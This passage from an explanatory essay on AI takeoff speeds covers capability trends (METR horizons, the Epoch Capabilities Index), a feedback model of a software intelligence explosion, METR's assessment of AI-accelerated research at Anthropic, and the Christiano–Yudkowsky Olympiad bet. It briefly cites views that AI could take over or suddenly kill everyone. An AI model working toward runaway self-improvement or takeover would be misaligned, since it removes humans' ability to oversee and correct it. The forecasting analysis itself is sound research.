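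A large gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike most of an employee's tasks. Epoch found similar weaknesses when it tested AI on its own staff's work. Naam's more important claim is that the gap has been widening, and by Faisal's account it has roughly tripled since June. If that continued, the horizon on real work would grow much more slowly than METR's, and METR's steep curve would describe only the kind of work developers can train on most easily. The company data covers only four or five months, which is too little to settle this.

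Someone who expects a threshold could fairly read the evaluation task as evidence that judgement is the missing ability and that the chart has been measuring something else. Models have made some progress on the task, though, which weakens that reading.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely stays useful for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3. If they got the same score on benchmark 2, they are probably about equally capable, so the second model's score on benchmark 3 is a reasonable guess at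 what the first would have scored.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the calculation estimates a capability $C$ for each model and a difficulty $D$ for each benchmark. With $a$ for how steeply scores on a benchmark rise, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Epoch fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table applies the formula to two invented tests with a difficulty of 160, a steep one with $a = 0.35$ and a shallow one with $a = 0.1$.

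| Capability | Steep test | Shallow test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3% | 27% |
| 155 | 15% | 38% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 85% | 62% |
| 170 | 97% | 73% |

Capability rises by the same 5 points in each row, but the steep test goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved while the shallow one changes slowly. A test tends to be steep if its questions are about equally hard, since a model that can answer one can answer most of them.

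A single score also hides differences between abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against placing people and AI on a single scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It estimates four abilities instead. A sudden gain in one ability might barely change the overall index, much as mastering multiplication barely changes a language model's average loss.

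### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

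Scores could rise as suddenly as they did in those 14 months even if AI kept improving at the pace it had already reached before the launch. On the invented steep test, scores go from 3% to 97% when capability rises by 20 points, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about 14 months apart.

So the score alone can't show a discontinuity. There was no earlier trend on Tier 4 to compare it with, and the revision means the two figures don't cover exactly the same problems. The example doesn't prove that mathematical ability grew smoothly either, since a real jump would also have brought scores close to the maximum. Showing a jump requires a test on which the models before and after it score near neither the minimum nor the maximum. The change was large for users either way, because the systems can now solve problems that were out of reach in 2025.

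### Epoch's search for an acceleration

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, suggests using it to detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, carried out such a search on four measures:

- the Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- a combined index of several mathematics benchmarks
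- an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools

Epoch compared eight ways of drawing the trend. The simplest was one straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and earlier ones, and a third allowed a single bend. The other five were curves that steepened over time. The gentlest steepened only slightly, while the sharpest reached infinity on a particular date.

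A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, added the next result and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models, and the main conclusions held in all four.

Progress on three of the measures had sped up. The separate lines predicted them best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times faster afterward. Several steepening curves predicted them nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact growth rate. The data don't firmly establish whether the rate changed suddenly or smoothly.

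The step is a jump in level, as people who expect thresholds predict, but it seems to have been small. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about two hours for o3, released 11 months later. That rise would have taken nearly two and a half years at the old rate, so it was about a year and a half ahead of trend. However, it includes some of the faster growth that followed the step, as well as gains from several models released in between. It also covers the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that measuring tasks by human time exaggerates progress.

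Testing on later data partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that trends look smooth only in hindsight. But Epoch knew by 2026 to fit a separate trend line to reasoning models, which a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to do. Epoch also notes that companies increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run models in the same few months, so step-by-step reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

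WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't been training models for such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. If reasoning had raised one general ability, progress on WeirdML should probably have accelerated too. This is modest evidence that the acceleration was narrower than the index suggests, and it counts against treating reasoning models as the arrival of general intelligence.

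### Tasks done without written reasoning

The forecast in these records that missed by the most was about what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this with a separate set of 37 benchmarks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that the time horizon without written steps would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

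If the 30-minute estimate is right, Astra was three or four years early. That is still well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is a much bigger surprise than anything in METR's main record. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left little room to measure any further ability.

Christiano's argument may explain why the surprise came on this measure. He expects jumps to be rarer in the measures people work hardest to improve, and developers of reasoning models mostly want good answers, whether or not the model writes out its steps. People who expect thresholds can reply that nobody predicted this jump five months ahead, even with seven years of data. AI Impacts would wait for a second result like it before revising the trend.

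## Whether AI doing AI research would turn a smooth curve into a sudden one

The record of AI progress since 2019 comes mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI takes over that work, each improvement could speed up the next, and the past trend may be a poor guide to future progress. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

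The argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. A better designer works faster, but the next improvement may also take more work. Progress speeds up only if the gain in speed outweighs any added work. This feedback doesn't require a threshold in learning like the one Byrnes expects.

Much of the recent modelling comes from Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI able to do all AI research could set off runaway AI progress even without more computer chips.

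### The feedback model

Let $S$ be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let $R$ be all the research done so far. A simple model has two rules:

$$S = R^{\,r} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S$$

Under the first rule, software doubles in quality $r$ times whenever total research doubles. Under the second, AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good does research twice as fast.

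Each doubling of software therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes about 1.35 times as long. If $r$ is 1.3, each needs 1.7 times as much research and takes 0.85 times as long. The first doubling in the table takes a year.

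| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |

In the runaway case, with $r$ at 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of them would add up to less than seven years. No real software can improve without limit, so $r$ would eventually have to fall. With $r$ at 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

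The model assumes a fixed stock of chips, a constant $r$ and no months-long waits for training runs. It also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers has the same effect as doubling their speed. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a fuller version that includes the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from adding more workers in parallel.

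### Why even a runaway is usually continuous

If ideas never got harder to find, every doubling would take the same amount of research. Research would go twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before. No value of $r$ makes doubling times shrink faster than this. If the last doubling took a year, the model's infinite point is therefore at least another year away. With $r$ at 1.3, it is nearly six years away.

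Someone who had plotted the earlier doublings could therefore predict the next one, so this progress is fast but continuous. Being able to predict it may help little near the end, because once a doubling takes a week, a period six times as long is only six weeks.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The larger speed-up is roughly the size of what AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity, but it would come from a steepening curve rather than a single jump.

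### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing growth in research with improvement in software. For example, if total research doubled three times while the computing power needed for a given result halved four times, $r$ would be 4/3. Eth and Davidson found that the evidence on algorithms suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning $r$ could be above 1 in this model.

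Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. At 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, and at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long, so the evidence is compatible with anything from a quick slowdown to almost the fastest acceleration the model allows.

The estimates are so wide partly because research is hard to measure. Laboratories hired more people and bought more chips during the same years, and their effects are hard to separate. The estimates also date from 2025, before AI was doing much of the research, and $r$ may have changed since.

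### Limits on computing power

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out whether most ideas work, and experiments need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If that computing power doesn't grow, four times the labour produces only twice the research. A doubling of software then makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and a runaway requires $r$ to be above 2. If $r$ is 1.3, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before.

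One reply is that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the condition for a runaway goes back to $r$ above 1. This reply is convincing for small experiments but weaker for ideas that researchers can test only on the largest models, because those models tend to grow as fast as efficiency improves.

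Eth and Davidson also consider another limit, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They think both limits can be overcome, since more efficient algorithms can also shorten training. But even a few months' delay would matter a great deal once the model predicted doublings in weeks.

### The hardest step

If coding takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding can at most double the researcher's output, because the human still has to do the other half of the work. AI that instantly does 90% of the work can raise output up to tenfold, and AI that does 99% can raise it up to a hundredfold.

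This is a reason to doubt that a runaway will happen soon, but also a reason to expect a sharper change later. Raising the automated share of research from 90% to 99% has a much larger effect than raising it from 0% to 50%, so removing the last human steps might speed up research abruptly. The change would be smoother if different kinds of research were fully automated at different times, which seems likely.

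Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. If other work had taken half their time and were a strict bottleneck, the amount of code could at most have doubled.

The conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with it. A commenter on Kwa's note said they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Deciding what to try may be the hardest step. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

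### Harder ideas

The model already accounts for the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. Even with $r$ at 1.3, each doubling takes 70% more research than the last. The growing difficulty prevents a runaway only if it rises quickly enough to keep $r$ below 1, so pointing out that progress needs ever more researchers doesn't settle the matter without knowing how many more.

It also matters whether $r$ falls. Researchers may find the easiest improvements first and then approach the limits of what software can do with a given chip. In that case, a runaway could start and then fade after several doublings.

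### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

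METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
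| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

A faster pace of AI progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. Epoch had already linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which didn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause this time, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. AI still couldn't on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's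 researchers reported early signs that it might soon.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be one of the assessment's most important findings, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

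METR has some independence from AI companies. It relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

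Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

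The assessment also affects whether progress looks sudden. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace. With the unreleased models included, progress looks like continuous acceleration, so a change that seemed sudden to outsiders could have seemed continuous to the company's own researchers.

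### A new model and a controlled trial

METR evaluated one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, rather than a whole company. It relied on access to the model, a questionnaire Anthropic completed and an interview with a researcher there. It also gave the model the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which METR (2026) describes as a constrained version of a popular AI research competition. Competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

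Mythos 5.2 did very well on the speedrun, but METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The evaluation gives no numerical estimate of how much the model speeds up research. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

A randomised trial can measure a speed-up more directly, but it has become hard to compare developers using AI with developers working without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Losing them probably made the measured speed-up too small. Developers' time was also hard to measure when they had several agents running at once.

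METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

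The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Anthropic assessment, but it is a pilot on a single task whose result is easy to check. The speed-up might differ on another task or at another standard of performance. The pilot also compared one model with another, so the benefit of AI over no AI could be much larger. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, making all research labour 1.8 times faster would make research only about 1.3 times faster.

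### What a doubled pace implies

If Anthropic's overall progress has doubled because of AI, its researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Suppose software and growth in training compute each used to provide half of its progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Squaring that range to account for the limit on experiments gives a speed-up in labour of four to nine times.

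Cotra thinks the present figure may be closer to ten, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. A tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. The calculation depends on its assumptions, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

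What happens next depends on $r$. Suppose software used to double every 12 months, AI has cut this to 6, and the simple model applies from now on.

| $r$ | Next three doublings | Improvement in one year | Improvement in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8 and 11 months | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.3 | 6, 5 and 4 months | 4.6 times | 48 times |

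At the old pace, software would improve twofold in one year and fourfold in two. With $r$ at 0.7, the pace returns to its old level within about two years. With $r$ at 1, the doubled pace lasts. With $r$ at 1.3, the pace doubles again after about 20 months.

After the first year, the average pace would be 1.8, 2 or 2.2 times the old one, depending on $r$. All three values fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so its finding of a factor of two can't be used to tell whether a runaway has begun.

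Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The simple model is slower than that with a 6-month doubling and an $r$ of 1.3. Getting there within a year would probably require a higher $r$, a small remaining distance to superintelligence, or a rapid rise in the share of research that AI can do. The rapid rise is the hardest to rule out, because the pace has already doubled and AI is not yet doing all of Anthropic's research.

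## Observations that would separate the two views

Much of the evidence on AI progress, like METR's finding about Anthropic, fits more than one account of what comes next. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until AI suddenly kills everyone, so their predictions are the same until then. After a long search, the two found a disagreement that events would settle soon.

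### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold standard in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

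Christiano set out detailed terms on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. For the last contest, developers had to choose the system and its settings before 15 July 2025. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, as students do, and got no credit for partial solutions. It could write proofs in ordinary or formal language, but could submit only one per problem. A company could mark its own results if the marking was defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. Yudkowsky had spoken more loosely of an AI having the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano would have given an AI about a 10% chance of succeeding on the 2025 problems by that later date.

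Google DeepMind's system solved five problems completely and scored 35 out of 42 within the time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The contest's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI's model solved the same five, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that OpenAI hadn't officially entered and that the IMO certified only Google's results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that, according to the IMO's president, the organization couldn't check how much computing power the systems used or whether people had helped them. A commenter on Christiano's post says that the market settled as "yes" and that Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on gold, but no system solved the sixth and hardest problem.

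The win is weak evidence. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so it shifts relative trust toward Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one "bit". If no AI had won gold, the shift toward Christiano would have been a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

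Christiano also said in advance that a win would hardly test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no earlier trend. Even so, he thought a win might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the smooth effects of scale.

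The choice of problems also helped the systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a difficulty scale on which the hardest problems rate 50. The five problems they solved rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. Earlier systems could solve problems of that difficulty, so Epoch thinks the result mainly showed better reliability. In a typical year, with two hard problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

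The best AI score was 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and two Chinese companies reached a perfect 42 in July 2026, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. This rise of 7 points a year is poor evidence of smooth progress, because the problems differed in difficulty each year and the 2024 systems took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems.

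Most other forecasters had been more surprised than Yudkowsky. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts put the probability of Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent general forecasting records, put it at 2.3%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A good forecast about the Olympiad is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about takeoff.

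### When world output will double

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano made a forecast that bears more directly on the dispute. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubled in two years.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
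| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| About 23 years | 3% |

The last row is close to the present rate. In July 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast global growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to the Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026). Demand linked to AI has partly offset the effects of war in the Middle East, but growth is still below the 3.4% estimated for 2025, as reported in Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). For output to double in four years, it would have to grow about six times as fast as it does now.

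History gives Christiano's forecast some support. AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found that this happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Both cases came in the millennia after people began farming, so the pattern of a slower doubling coming first may be least reliable when the economy is changing most. Estimates of output that long ago are also very rough.

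Yudkowsky expects world economic growth to stay near 5% until AI takes over, because regulation and slow adoption would keep useful AI out of much of the economy. Today's growth of 3% therefore doesn't favour either side. Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether world growth would reach 10% in some year before AI took over, which Christiano thought very likely. Yudkowsky said such growth would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if it clearly came from widespread AI, but he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. They didn't settle on terms, partly because Yudkowsky couldn't win such a bet until it was too late to matter.

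The forecast could also fail even if AI improved smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on the economy until it was almost powerful enough to transform it. A reply to that essay considers a case where AI can replace people at any task and its output triples every year. World output would first double within a year when AI's output grew from equal to people's to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output would have grown from almost nothing to match people's, so the economy would already have doubled and Christiano would be right.

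If AI's output instead grew tenfold a year, AI would be producing about an eighth as much as people at the start of the first year in which world output doubled. Over the previous four years, the economy would have grown by only about a quarter, including ordinary growth of 3% a year. Christiano's forecast would then be wrong even though AI's output had grown smoothly, so it is a poor test of whether AI ability jumps, though a good test of how much warning people would get from economic growth.

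### Tests that could give an answer sooner

Learning curves would be a more direct test. Researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated kinds of task, leaving one copy untrained on any of them, then teach every copy a new kind of task and count the examples each needed. If generality is the sum of many partial transfers, the number should fall gradually as the variety of earlier tasks increases. If today's models lack an essential component, the copies should hardly differ on tasks unlike any in their training, while a system that had the component would need far fewer examples on nearly all of them. Some of the new tasks should come from neglected fields, since Yudkowsky thinks a decisive method might show its strength there first.

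Hernandez and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Python, and Asawa and colleagues did so for agents that remember earlier work. Neither group measured how the resources needed for a new kind of task change as the number of earlier kinds grows.

Forecasters could also publish a predicted trend before the next models appear, specifying the harness to use and how large an error would count as a jump. Epoch's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did something similar before the 2025 Olympiad by discussing what different results might mean. Forecasters should compare their predictions with a simple extension of the past trend, which individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat.

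But an accurate forecast would be weak evidence, because both sides expect most years to follow the trend. Suppose one person puts the chance of a jump each year at 5% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without a jump would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.5, while a single jump would favour the first by a factor of 5.

Repeated training runs could show whether different abilities depend on the same component. Zhao and colleagues changed only the random start between runs and tested one skill at a time. Researchers could instead test ten unrelated skills in every run. Suppose half the runs learn any given skill. If the skills arrive independently, only about one run in 1,000 will learn all ten. If they all depend on one component, half the runs will learn all ten and the other half none. Training this many times is practical only for small models, so finding that skills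 arrive independently in them wouldn't rule out a threshold in larger ones.

The remaining test would be whether language models can do work whose results are slow or hard to check. People who think the models lack something essential expect them to struggle with it. The Olympiad provides a little evidence against that view. No program can reliably mark a proof in ordinary language, yet Epoch AI found no logical gaps in the systems' proofs of the five problems. Forecasting is another example of such work, because the answers may take months to arrive. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second to 22nd place on one forecasting leaderboard in the year to October 2025, as language models moved ahead.

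But developers can train a model on old forecasting questions whose answers are known. A stricter test would use a task with no archive of past questions and answers. For example, models could choose between untried research projects, and researchers could carry out all of them to see which succeeded.

### An illustration of how transfer could produce a sudden gain

The first of these tests bears on both questions, how well a system transfers what it learns and how suddenly it becomes general. As an invented illustration, suppose a learner's first task costs 1 unit of data and effort, and its $n$-th task costs

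$$n^{-g}$$

The number $g$ measures how much earlier learning reduces the effort needed for later tasks. If $g$ is 0, nothing transfers and every task takes the same effort. The table shows how many tasks the learner could master with 100 units of effort.

| $g$ | Cost of the 100th task | Tasks mastered with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | About 2,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | About 4 million |
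| 1 | 0.01 | About $10^{43}$ |
| 1.2 | 0.004 | Any number, for less than 5.6 units in total |

A modest improvement in transfer, $g$, from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the number of tasks by more than a thousand. Above 1, the effort each new task takes shrinks so quickly that the total never passes a fixed limit. A slow, steady rise in $g$ could therefore look like the sudden arrival of general intelligence to anyone who counted only tasks.

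There would still be some warning. With $g$ at 1.2, the first 10 tasks take about 2.5 units of effort, the first 1,000 about 4.3 and the first million about 5.3. Progress would be fast but continuous, and someone who had measured the effort for each task could see the curve steepening. Measuring this would also be practical, because the 100th task already takes a learner with $g$ at 0.9 two and a half times as much effort as one with $g$ at 1.1.

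The illustration leaves out the part of each task that earlier learning can't help with, which is $a$ in Baxter's formula. If every task also requires at least 0.01 units of its own, a learner with $g = 1.2$ can master only about 9,500 tasks with 100 units. Researchers would therefore need to measure both $g$ and this minimum, using tasks different enough that the learner isn't just practising the same thing.

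### Results that would and wouldn't decide

The last column of the table lists results that both sides could accept without changing their minds.

| Test | Expected if progress is gradual | Expected if there is a sharp threshold | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad bet | Gold less likely by 2025 (8%) | Gold more likely by 2025 (16%) | Gold in a year with five easier problems |
| World output | It doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Growth stays near 5% until very late | Growth of about 3% now |
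| Learning curves on new kinds of task | Each increase in variety saves some examples | Little saving at first, then a large one on nearly every task | Savings only on tasks that resemble the training |
| Trends fixed in advance | Small errors in both directions | One large error across many measures | Several accurate years, or one surprise on a narrow measure |
| Repeated training runs | Unrelated skills appear in different runs | Unrelated skills appear together in the same runs | A single skill that some runs learn and others don't |
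| Work that is slow or hard to check | Steady improvement, perhaps behind mathematics and code | Little progress until a new method arrives, then rapid gains | Slow improvement over a year or two |
| Falling cost of each task | $g$ rises slowly, or each task keeps a minimum cost | Costs suddenly collapse in many fields | $g$ of about 0.5 in one family of tasks |
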